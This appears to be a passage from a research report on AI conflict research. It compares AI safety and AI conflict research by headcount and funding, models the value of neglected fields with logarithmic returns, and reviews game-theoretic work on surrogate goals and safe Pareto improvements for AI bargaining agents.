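McAleese's technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Readers found the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly low. He replied that he had looked for teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability and could be missing many employees who work on safety some of the time.

No full count of the field for 2026 seems to exist, but Olson (2026) roughly estimated safety staffing at AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March. *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives the total as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them are at OpenAI, compared with McAleese's figure of 15.

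OpenAI is unlikely to have hired that many alignment researchers in six months. The column doesn't define safety, so its total may include people who handle abuse by users, test products before release or write policy. McAleese's count of 85 for the three companies he covers is probably too low for technical safety, and 373 is probably too high.

### An estimate for 2026

McAleese's technical list has 519 people, excluding those at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A year's growth at 21% raises that to about 630, and adding 50% for people he missed raises it to about 940. If two-thirds of the 373 company staff do technical safety work, which is a guess, they add about 250, for a total of about 1,200.

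To estimate alignment proper, one can sort McAleese's list by what each organisation mainly does. Of the 604 people, 100 are at organisations that evaluate models, 82 at interpretability groups, 48 at training programmes and shared offices, and 21 at security companies. Another 29 work on control, forecasting, multi-agent systems or the risk that bad institutions become permanent. Removing all of them leaves 324, or 54%. McAleese puts Anthropic's whole team under interpretability, but the 324 includes it because the company also works on alignment. Some of the others in the 324 study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, so half is a fair estimate. Counting interpretability as alignment raises the share to two-thirds.

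| FTE in 2026 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment proper | 300 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Technical AI safety | 700 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| All AI safety | 1,100 | 1,850 | 3,000 |

The low figure for technical safety is close to McAleese's count plus a year's growth, with no correction for people he missed. The high figure doubles his count of people outside the companies, includes all 373 company staff and allows for faster hiring in 2026. For all AI safety, the central estimate adds 650 non-technical staff, which is his figure of 500 plus 30% growth.

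### Grants

Most private money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1bn in 2026, including $352m it committed in August.

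Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a platform that runs a public grants marketplace, collects figures for the other large funders:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | AI safety and some other catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity, effects on young people |
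| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | AI safety, mostly through advice to donors |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | several causes, including cooperative AI and animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | safety capacity, governance and international cooperation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | mostly AI risk |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | mostly AI risk |
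| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | urgent gaps in AI safety |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | academic research on AI safety |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | mostly small grants |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | |

Many of these figures are guesses, especially for 2026, and some money appears in more than one row. The two figures for Coefficient Giving in 2025 also differ in scope. Manifund reaches $409m by adding up two of its public grant lists, while $351m is Coefficient Giving's own total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Neither total has a separate figure for alignment.

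The UK's Alignment Project has £27m from governments, companies and philanthropists, and UK AISI chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines alignment as research into AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. At £100,000 per person per year, the fund would support about 135 people for two years. Many would be academics of the kind McAleese's method misses.

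The £27m is not an annual budget. In February 2026, the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round would open, but UK AISI now thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. Some of the fund's backers, including Schmidt Sciences, also appear in the table above.

Large grants create the same problem. Coefficient Giving has approved $160m for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, had described what is probably the same organisation under the name Sequent, which hoped to reach 40 to 80 staff within a couple of years. Even with 80 staff, $160m would be $2m per person, so the grant must cover several years, a lot of computing, or both. Coefficient Giving is also giving Redwood Research, which works on AI control, more than $70m over two years. *FAR.AI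 Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes the research nonprofit's total for 2025 as commitments, and McAleese counts only 15 people there.

If Coefficient Giving's average grant lasts two years and recipients spend it evenly, its commitments paid for about $260m of work in 2025 and would pay for about $675m in 2026. The estimate below uses the $351m committed in 2025. That is probably too low for 2026, but the conflict figures rest largely on 2024 accounts and exclude the $10m call for multi-agent research, so using the newest commitments only for alignment would make the comparison unfair.

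### Company spending is unknown

None of the large AI companies appears to publish what it spends on alignment. The amounts they do disclose are mostly gifts to outside researchers, which are almost no guide to spending on their own teams. OpenAI gave £5.6m to the Alignment Project. AI developers and philanthropists together put over $10m into a fund described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Manifund reports that Nvidia promised computing worth $250m over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

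Counting published research is a possible substitute for counting people and money. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures the safety share of what AI companies publish, but calls the link between that share and the real question dubious. If a company publishes its safety work and keeps the rest secret, its safety share will look too high.

Salaries alone give a minimum estimate of about £63m a year, assuming 250 people at £250,000 each, the figure used for company researchers in the conflict count. Computing costs could raise the total to several times that, since alignment researchers inside a company may train and test very large models.

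| Technical AI safety | Annual estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | £276m | $351m committed in 2025 |
| Other private funders | £62m | half of their $157m for 2025, to exclude governance and other causes |
| UK AISI | £24m | half the Alignment Project's fund, plus 100 staff at £100,000 |
| AI companies | £63m | salaries only |
| Total | £425m | |

The conversions use $1.27 to the pound, as on the conflict side. If half the money goes to alignment proper, as with people, that is about £210m. Counting the whole $566m in grants brings the total for all AI safety to about £530m. All three figures leave out other governments' spending and most university funding.

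### The ratios

The table below uses the central estimates for both fields. Its first two rows are matched and its last two are not.

| Comparison | People | Ratio | Money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow conflict and alignment proper | 15 and 600 | 40 | £1.3m and £210m | 160 |
| Middle conflict and technical AI safety | 80 and 1,200 | 15 | £8m and £425m | 53 |
| Narrow conflict and all AI safety | 15 and 1,850 | 120 | £1.3m and £530m | 410 |
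| Wide conflict and alignment proper | 500 and 600 | 1.2 | £38m and £210m | 5.5 |

Someone fundraising for conflict research is most likely to make the mistake in the third row, which compares a specialised group inside one field with everyone in the other, including lobbyists and the people who run training courses. That choice of whom to count triples the ratio for people. The fourth row errs in the opposite direction by leaving out the chatbot engineers, which makes conflict look hardly neglected.

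Mixing years distorts the ratio further. Dividing the $1.85bn that funders expect to give to all AI safety in 2026 by £1.3m of conflict spending gives a ratio of about 1,100. Using a cumulative total would distort it even more. *Announcing Trace*, for example, introduces a database of $2.8bn in AI safety funding, but the grants go back to 2003 and some of the amounts are rough estimates.

Even the matched ratios have wide ranges. Dividing the lowest alignment count by the highest narrow conflict count gives 7.5, and dividing the highest alignment count by the lowest narrow conflict count gives 200. Both counts are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, combining them on a logarithmic scale (as the square root of the sum of squares) gives a range of about 12 to 130 around the central estimate of 40. The same calculation gives 5 to 40 for the middle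 boundary.

The ratio for money is 160, four times the ratio for people. Part of the difference is real, because alignment groups buy more computing and include more highly paid company staff. The rest comes from accounting, because grants to alignment organisations also pay for people they haven't hired yet, while the conflict estimate is mostly the cost of people already at work. At the salaries assumed in the conflict estimate, 600 alignment researchers would cost about £65m, and the ratio would be 50, close to the ratio for people.

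The gap in money is probably widening. By Manifund's figures, AI safety grants will more than triple between 2025 and 2026. If alignment spending eventually grows by the same factor and narrow conflict spending stays at £1.3m, the ratio between them will rise from 160 to about 500. Headcounts will take longer to change, since new organisations need time to hire.

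## Working out what neglect implies for one more researcher

If another field has 20 times as many researchers as conflict research, an extra researcher has a 20-fold advantage in conflict research only if progress in each field grows with the logarithm of the resources put into it. That assumption is reasonable for most research but least reliable for very small fields. The headcount ratio also doesn't show why a field is small or how long it will stay small.

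### The break-even

Let $R$ be the number of full-time researchers in a field, and $P$ the fraction of its problem that they have solved. With logarithmic returns,

$$P = k \ln R + c$$

The constant $c$ only sets the starting point. Tractability is $k$, and 1% more researchers solve about $k$% of the problem. The slope of the curve is $k/R$, which is the fraction of the problem that one extra researcher solves. Let $S$ be importance, the good that solving the whole problem would do. The extra researcher then does $Sk/R$ of good. Writing C for conflict and A for alignment, the conflict researcher does more good when

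$$\frac{S_C k_C}{R_C} > \frac{S_A k_A}{R_A}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{S_C k_C}{S_A k_A} > \frac{R_C}{R_A}$$

Take illustrative counts of 30 conflict researchers and 600 alignment researchers. The break-even is 30/600, or 1/20, so conflict research wins if its importance times its tractability is more than 5% of alignment's. With 150 conflict researchers, the break-even rises to 1/4. (The central estimates of 15 and 600 would put it at 1/40.)

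Suppose a reader thinks preventing AI conflict would do a fifth as much good as solving alignment, and that doubling conflict research would solve half as large a share of its problem as doubling alignment research would. The product is 1/10. If 30 people work on conflict, an extra conflict researcher does twice as much good as an extra alignment researcher. If 150 do, an extra conflict researcher does two-fifths as much good as an extra alignment researcher. But if the count is higher because the field is defined more broadly, $S_C$ has to rise as well.

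Readers who have a view about importance can work out how tractable conflict research would need to be:

| $S_C/S_A$, the reader's input | $k_C/k_A$ needed with 30 and 600 | $k_C/k_A$ needed with 150 and 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/20 | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 1/20 | 1 | 5 |
| 1/100 | 5 | 25 |

Only the ratio of the two tractabilities matters, so it is enough to estimate how much of each problem would be solved by doubling the effort on it. 80,000 Hours suggests 10% to 100% for a problem where progress is easy and about 1% where it is slow. That hundredfold range is more than large enough to cancel out a headcount ratio of 20. 80,000 Hours also treats a difference of three points or less between two problems' total scores as a close call. A headcount ratio of 20 adds 2.6 points on its scale and a ratio of 4 adds 1.2, so with either ratio the comparison would still be a close call if the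 problems were otherwise equal.

The rule also shows roughly how far the field should grow. In the example with a product of 1/10, conflict research keeps its advantage until it has 60 people, a tenth of alignment's 600. After that, the next researcher does more good in alignment. A donor who could fund 100 people would therefore overestimate the gain by multiplying the first person's advantage by 100.

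All this assumes the extra researcher would be equally good at either job, which is often false. 80,000 Hours thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. *Against neglectedness* argues that one should therefore compare pairings of a person and a cause, rather than causes alone. For an engineer who would be five times as productive in alignment, conflict research is the better choice only if the product is above 1/4, rather than 1/20.

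### Why a logarithm

There are two theoretical arguments for the logarithm. Cotton-Barratt sets out one of them in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Imagine a problem that needs some amount of work $D$, with no benefit until somebody has done all of it. Nobody knows $D$ even to the nearest power of ten, so each doubling between a lowest plausible value $x$ and a highest plausible value $y$ is equally likely to contain it. The chance of success by the time people have done $z$ work is

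$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

This makes $k$ equal to $1/\ln(y/x)$. If the problem needs between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, $k$ is about 0.14 and each doubling adds a 10% chance of success. After 100 researcher-years without success, the lower values of $D$ are ruled out, and the next doubling has a 15% chance of success. The chance rises after failure because the model assumes that the problem is solvable.

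The other argument concerns fields made up of many separate problems, which probably describes both conflict research and alignment better. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulty of these problems varies over several orders of magnitude and that the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable. If researchers solve the easiest first, each tenfold increase in difficulty yields about as many solutions as the last but takes ten times the resources, so returns are roughly logarithmic. Returns are also close to logarithmic if researchers pick the best-value problems first. They diminish more slowly if researchers work on everything at once and the supply of problems is limited. In one of his spreadsheet models, with 100 problems, doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units divided the marginal return by 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, the factor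 was 1.9.

The historical evidence fits logarithmic returns fairly well. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites Nicholas Rescher's observation that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States followed the same pattern, though there may be other reasons for that. The evidence also depends on how one measures progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many transistors, as the author notes in a discussion below *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* Conflict research has no unit of progress comparable to a transistor or a drug approval.

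Steady progress also offers a way to estimate $k$. Cotton-Barratt supposes that medical research grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life every decade. Each 3% increase then adds 0.6 months, so a doubling would add about 14 months. The same method would work for alignment or conflict research if people could agree on what fraction of either problem gets solved each year, which they can't at present.

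In these models, $R$ is all the work done so far, whereas a headcount measures work per year. Using total work instead of headcount only moves the break-even from 1/20 to 1/19 here, though it could matter a lot if one field were much older than the other or had grown much faster. If 30 people have worked on conflict for six years, they have done 180 researcher-years. If alignment now has 600 people and has always grown by 21% a year, McAleese's estimate for technical AI safety, its total is about 3,460 researcher-years, or about 19 times as many.

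The shape of the curve makes a bigger difference. Cotton-Barratt mentions a paper in which Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number, and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root one in young fields. If conflict research and alignment are both still young, with 30 and 600 people respectively, $k$ multiplies a square root instead of a logarithm, and the break-even is the square root of 1/20, or about 1/4.5. Neglect would still favour conflict research, but by a factor of 4.5 instead of 20. I don't put much weight on this, because the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress.

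### Too small to be useful

A very small field may have increasing returns, so that its tenth researcher achieves more than its first. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, came to this view after looking at obscure animal welfare problems such as the treatment of baitfish. People who start work on a new cause have to build knowledge from scratch, without mentors, and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. Šimčikas considers this a minor argument against new causes and thinks the value of finding out whether they are promising can outweigh it.

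Economics doesn't rule out increasing returns in a research field. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* explains that a firm with increasing returns can expand, undercut its rivals and keep growing until its returns stop increasing. In a research field, this happens only if donors notice the increasing returns and respond to them. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are possible at very small scales, but more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem area. However, CLR alone employs a large part of this field, so increasing returns within CLR could mean increasing returns across much of the field.

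A minimum useful size is the extreme case. Suppose protection against AI threats requires 1,000 researcher-years of work and anything less is worthless. Thirty people would finish in 33 years, and a 31st would bring the date forward by about 13 months. A field of 150 would finish in under seven years, and one more person would save only 16 days. A minimum size defeats the case for joining a small field when there is also a deadline, but not by itself. If the protection has to be ready in ten years, the field needs 100 people, and the 31st achieves nothing unless about 70 more follow.

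The best reply is that nobody knows the minimum. Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem already assumes that partial work is worthless, and its logarithmic returns come from uncertainty about the minimum. He makes an exception for problems with a large component of predictable size. If a solution needs 1,000 units of routine work on top of an unknown amount of research, the first few hundred units have no chance of success. A safeguard that every major AI developer had to install and test might fit this exception, but a theorem about bargaining would not.

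Conflict researchers can also draw on game theory, international relations and machine learning, so set-up costs should be lower than for a cause that starts from nothing. A reader of Šimčikas's essay suggested judging a cause by how much one is prepared to invest, since a large grant may cover set-up costs that would use up a small one. By that standard, a field could be a good choice for a donor who can hire 20 researchers even if it is a poor one for a single independent researcher.

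If projects stalled because the field had nobody to build a testing environment or check a proof, that would be evidence that conflict research is below its minimum useful size. A rise in productivity per person as the field grew would also be evidence of this. If researchers working alone or in pairs keep producing results that other people use, the objection is probably wrong.

### Small because it is hopeless

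Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, but few institutes study how to prevent it. 80,000 Hours points out that this is partly because many scientists think prevention would be very hard. Conflict research could be a small field for the same reason. Capable people may have looked at it, decided that nobody could make progress, and gone to work on alignment instead.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* makes this precise by adding a term, $u$, to the logarithmic model. An observer estimates a problem's importance and tractability, but the true value is that estimate plus $u$, which the observer can't see. If other funders know something about $u$, they will give less to problems where it is negative, so a small budget suggests that $u$ is negative.

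At the extreme, this argument implies that neglect is worthless as a guide. If all funders shared the same values and had all the relevant information, they would move money and people until an extra researcher did equal good in both fields. Then $S_C k_C/S_A k_A$ would equal $R_C/R_A$, and a headcount ratio of 1/20 would reflect the funders' judgement that conflict research deserved a twentieth as much effort as the other field.

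Most people should give the funders' judgment some weight without trusting it completely. If a reader's own estimate of the product is 1/5, conflict research has a fourfold advantage with 30 and 600 researchers. If the reader gives equal weight to the 1/20 implied by the headcounts and takes the geometric mean, the product falls to 1/10 and the advantage to a factor of two.

Having different values is a good reason to disagree with other funders. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) distinguishes between a cause that has few resources and one that you care about much more than the rest of society does. The second kind of neglect is more useful here. Suppose well-informed funders have divided their money correctly by their own values, and you think preventing conflict is three times as important, relative to alignment, as they do. An extra conflict researcher then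 does three times as much good by your values as an extra alignment researcher. This advantage equals the size of the disagreement, whether the headcount ratio between the two fields is 4 or 20.

A field can also be neglected for reasons unrelated to values or tractability, and *Neglectedness is not enough* treats the existence of such reasons as a condition for using the heuristic at all. Conflict research has some plausible ones. It is young, and it sits between disciplines, where 80,000 Hours expects academia to leave gaps. It also depends heavily on one donor, so its size reflects that donor's budget more than any expert consensus.

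Even a strong suspicion that the problem is hopeless may not rule out working on it. In the comments on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt notes that if a problem has probability $p$ of being solvable, the value of working on it is $p$ times what it would be if you were sure it was solvable. Someone who thought there was an 80% chance that conflict research was hopeless would divide $k_C$ by five. That would turn the fourfold advantage above into a slight disadvantage, but would only reduce a tenfold advantage to a twofold one.

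The most useful evidence would be the reasons people gave for leaving the field or refusing to fund it. If a funder read several proposals and thought none could work, that would be much stronger evidence than if the funder had never considered the subject. CLR's recent move towards research on personas deserves some weight, since CLR knows the field well and cares about s-risks. But it may have moved because it found something better, and it still works on safe Pareto improvements. If its researchers said they had run out of promising ideas about bargaining, I would lower $k_C$ considerably.

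### Effort still to come

Work that nobody does now may get done later, so Cotton-Barratt argues that research today should be valued by how much further along the field will be at each future date because of it. If AI conflict becomes dangerous ten years from now, $R$ should include all the work people and machines will have done by then. A larger $R$ makes the gain from an extra researcher-year, $k/R$, smaller, so a field that is about to grow is less neglected than its current size suggests.

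The table below gives some invented ten-year totals. It leaves out past work, which would hardly change the first break-even.

| What happens over ten years | Conflict, researcher-years | Alignment, researcher-years | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fields stay the same size | 300 | 6,000 | 1/20 |
| Companies add 300 useful researcher-years on bargaining | 600 | 6,000 | 1/10 |
| AI systems multiply the effort in each field by ten | 3,000 | 60,000 | 1/20 |
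| AI systems add 10,000 researcher-years to each field | 10,300 | 16,000 | about 2/3 |

The second row allows for companies that sell bargaining agents. Customers won't pay for a negotiator whose deals keep collapsing, so these companies have a reason to study honest communication and reliable promises. They have much less incentive to study threats and wars. Some customers may even want an agent that wins commitment races, which makes conflict more likely. Commercial effort should count only in proportion to how much it helps with catastrophic conflict, and some of it may count as negative. Making the same allowance for product work at AI companies would increase the figures in the alignment column.

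AI systems that do research could have a much larger effect, but the comparison depends less on how much research they do than on how people divide it between the two fields. If AI multiplies the work in both fields by ten, the break-even stays at 1/20, although an extra human researcher-year is worth a tenth as much in each. If AI adds the same large amount of work to both, conflict research loses almost all the advantage of being small. Equal amounts seem unlikely if the companies and funders that now favour alignment also assign the AI systems' work.

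The strongest reply to this objection is that most of the automated research may arrive after the date at which $R$ matters, because help is too late once an AI system has bound itself to a disastrous threat. Early work can also make later work more productive. *Against neglectedness* observes that a field may need a lot of groundwork before anyone can tell which problems are easy. In conflict research, that groundwork could mean defining a safe bargaining policy and building tests for it, so that AI systems have something specific to work on. Early work could also attract money that would otherwise go elsewhere, an effect the simple formula leaves out.

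Research published by companies that sell negotiating agents would help show whether they are filling the gap, if it covered threats and commitments and not just getting better prices. To assess automated research, one would want to know how much computing power AI developers assign to conflict compared with alignment, and whether their systems can make progress on conceptual questions about bargaining. Those questions are probably harder to automate than programming because their answers are harder to check.

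## Judging tractability from the theory produced so far

Theorists have shown that, in some idealised games, rivals can bargain as hard as they otherwise would and still avoid the worst outcome. This is encouraging, but the theorems assume things about AI systems that may not be true, and capable systems might discover the same methods without help. The results so far are therefore better evidence that theorists can prove more theorems than that their work will prevent conflict.

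We can judge a theoretical result by which cause of conflict it removes, what it assumes, and whether real AI systems could meet those assumptions. The relevant causes are private information, inability to commit, commitments made too early, and spite. The best-known results in this field remove none of these causes. They make the dispute less destructive but leave it unresolved, so how much of the damage they prevent also matters.

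### Surrogate goals

Caspar Oesterheld came up with surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gave the first public account a year later. Suppose Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82cm across. Bob then threatens to make the sphere instead of killing her. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and nobody dies.

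The trick isn't meant to make Alice better at resisting extortion. She should give in exactly as often as before. In its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes this condition more precisely. Let $p_O(d,c)$ be the chance that Alice gives in to demand $d$ when Bob threatens her original goal and carrying out the threat would cost him $c$. Let $p_S(d,c)$ be the same chance for a threat against the surrogate goal. The condition is

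$$p_S(d,c) = p_O(d, rc)$$

with $r$ slightly above 1. Bob then gets the same concessions from a slightly cheaper threat, so he prefers it.

Suppose Bob demands 10, Alice gives in 70% of the time, and Bob always carries out his threat when she refuses. Killing her would cost him 5, and making the sphere would cost him 4.9. He expects to gain 5.5 from the death threat (7 minus 1.5) and 5.53 from the sphere threat (7 minus 1.47). Alice pays 7 on average either way. If dying is as bad for her as losing 1,000, death threats also do her harm equivalent to losing another 300 on average, while sphere threats do no further harm to her original goals.

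This only works if Bob believes that Alice's goals have changed. Once they have, she has a reason to hide the change, because she doesn't want anyone to threaten to make spheres. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. The surrogate goal must also be unrelated to what she valued before, or one threat could target both. She would also have to commit to keeping the surrogate goal, since otherwise she could protect it with another one or delete it.

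The hardest condition to meet is that threats stay as attractive as they were. If the change makes threats less profitable, threateners may punish Alice for it by targeting her original goal. If it makes them more profitable, she will face more extortion. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who alone knows what each threat would cost him to carry out, a problem Baumann had already raised in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. In the example, a Bob who would have to spend 6 on the sphere expects only 5.2 from threatening it, so he goes back to threatening murder. Alice could get this Bob to threaten the sphere instead by giving in to sphere threats 72% of the time, but then a Bob who can make spheres for 4.9 would expect 5.83, and extortion would be more profitable than before.

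Surrogate goals can therefore limit the damage when bargaining fails because of secrets or clashing commitments, but not when it fails because of spite. If Bob wants Alice dead, destroying her sphere won't satisfy him. AI systems could probably meet the conditions better than people could. Developers could install the surrogate goal from the start, and a rival might verify it by running a faithful simulation of the system. It is less clear what happens when many agents adopt surrogate goals. If everyone in Alice's family picks a different surrogate, a threat to kill her still threatens all of them, while a threat to destroy her sphere threatens only her. Baumann sees no obvious way for the agents to coordinate their choices.

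### Replacing a war with a quarrel

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, turned the idea into mathematics. In their main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army. These are the payoffs to Aliceland and Bobbesia if both raise armies or neither does:

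| Demands | Both have armies | Neither has an army |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Each commission therefore does better by raising an army whatever the other does, so both will raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

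The governments can improve on this without knowing how their commissions will bargain. Each tells its commission not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The instructions apply only if both governments give them. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. Whenever they would have gone to war, unarmed leaders quarrel instead, and each country gets 1 rather than −3.

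Each side gains 4 whenever war would have happened, and nothing otherwise, so its expected gain is four times the probability of war. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war would happen one time in 16, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If both commissions were certain to demand the desert, each country would gain 4.

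In symbols, let $\Gamma$ be the original game, $\Gamma^s$ the new one, $\Pi(\cdot)$ the outcome that the delegates reach, and $u$ the payoffs to the original parties. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if, with certainty,

$$u(\Pi(\Gamma^s)) \ge u(\Pi(\Gamma))$$

for every party. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this holds exactly when one can match the outcomes of the two games so that the delegates' play always follows the matching and no match leaves anyone worse off. To find such matchings, they make two assumptions. Delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the rest do, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Delegates also play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

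Another theorem deals with cheating. If the parties submit computer programs that can read each other, and the default way of playing gives each party at least its minimax payoff (the lowest that the others can force on it), then some Nash equilibrium of the programs produces the SPI. In the desert example, each program would follow the new instructions if the other did too, and otherwise demand the desert with an army. If Bobbesia cheated, it would face an armed demand and get at most 0.

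Now suppose the delegates don't play matching games alike, and each commission instead knows that an unarmed quarrel is really worth 1 and bargains accordingly. Demanding is then always better than yielding, so both demand and both get 1. There is still no war, but the deal is no longer safe. If Bobbesia would have yielded under the old arrangement, Aliceland would have got 2, so the agreement leaves it 1 worse off. A government that expects its rival to back down would refuse to sign.

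AI delegates could plausibly meet some of the requirements. Developers can give software a payoff function, and Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest publishing the instructions as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that anyone can inspect. But their assumption about bad options generally requires that delegates can't make binding commitments, delegate further or play repeatedly. The systems that worry conflict researchers could do all of these things. Delegates might also respond to how outcomes are labelled, so an AI system trained on human writing could treat a war and a staged quarrel quite differently even if its instructions give them the same payoff.

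The method fails completely if the countries are so spiteful that each cares only about how far ahead of its rival it is. The war is then worth 0 to each (−3 minus −3), as is the quarrel (1 minus 1), so neither country has a reason to replace one with the other.

The method sometimes works without everyone's cooperation, which bears on the worry that protection is useless until every developer adopts it. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. Robot 1 is tempted to steal it, so Robot 2 guards it, which leaves both worse off. They also disagree about which project to work on. Robot 1's owner can bind it not to steal, but have it bargain over the project as if it might still steal and Robot 2 were still guarding. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource. If they would have worked on Robot 1's less preferred project, for example, the owners' payoffs rise from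 2 and 4 to 3 and 5. Every other outcome that could have happened without the commitment also improves for both owners, even though only one of them made it. As far as anyone knows, hardly any games allow this.

### Getting self-interested bargainers to agree

The desert example assumes that governments can't put probabilities on what their commissions will do. A government that is confident of winning might prefer to take its chances. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether parties that have such beliefs and maximise their expected payoff would still choose an SPI.

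Their example is two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, both users get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own user's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way, and then the meeting doesn't happen.

The remedy is a program that renegotiates. It makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash and the other program also renegotiates, it proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both. If the proposals match, the programs carry them out. Otherwise the original demands stand. Let $f$ turn each party's original program into a renegotiating one, with both using the same rule for proposals. Then for every pair of programs $\mathbf{p}$ and each party $i$,

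$$U_i(f(\mathbf{p})) \ge U_i(\mathbf{p})$$

The inequality is strict for at least one party in at least one case. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that if the parties are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation, each party likes some renegotiating version of its program at least as much as the original.

Unfortunately, the assistants could now disagree about the proposals. One might propose slot 1 and the other slot 2, which recreates the problem they were trying to solve. The 2024 paper offers a partial solution. Let $E$ be the set of efficient outcomes, meaning those on the Pareto frontier. The worst that party $i$ can do in any of them is

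$$u_i^{\text{PMM}} = \min_{a \in E} u_i(a)$$

Each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. A program can safely add outcomes that raise the other party's payoff to its Pareto meet minimum (PMM) but no higher, because they don't reward that party for holding out. For the meeting, the PMM is 1 for each user.

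The main theorem concerns subjective equilibria, in which each party's program is the best choice given its own beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. Take any such equilibrium with programs $\mathbf{p}$ and beliefs $\beta$ in which somebody gets less than its PMM. Then there are programs $\mathbf{p}'$ such that $(\mathbf{p}',\beta)$ is also a subjective equilibrium and

$$U_i(\mathbf{p}') \ge u_i^{\text{PMM}} \quad \text{for every } i$$

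The proof assumes that the parties know each other's payoffs, submit their programs simultaneously and can read each other's code exactly. They can choose from a continuous range of outcomes, and adding outcomes that are better for everyone never makes the rule pick something worse. They are also certain that nobody will punish them for using these programs or for adding the extra outcomes. Even then, the theorem shows only that they would be at least as happy with the new programs, so they must break ties in favour of having more ways to agree.

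The guarantee can also be weak. In the territorial dispute at the start of the report, the territory is worth 100 and war is worth 30 to one country and 10 to the other. If total surrender is a possible settlement, each country's PMM is 0. Both countries do better than that by fighting, so the theorem doesn't prevent the war. If the losses were 90 each instead of 30, war would be worth −30 and −50, and the guarantee would leave the countries at least 30 and 50 better off than war. The guarantee therefore protects against outcomes worse than surrender, which include the most catastrophic wars but not every war people would want to prevent. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no stronger guarantee is possible in general, because there are always subjective equilibria in which the parties fail to improve on the PMM.

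Judged by the test for theoretical results, this work reduces the effect of premature commitments, as long as each commitment left room for renegotiation. It requires each side to read the other's program, which is probably the hardest requirement for AI systems to meet, because having a neural network's weights doesn't tell you what it will do in a negotiation. But an AI system might delegate the negotiation to a much simpler program that others can audit, which is the kind of arrangement the Center on Long-Term Risk has in mind.

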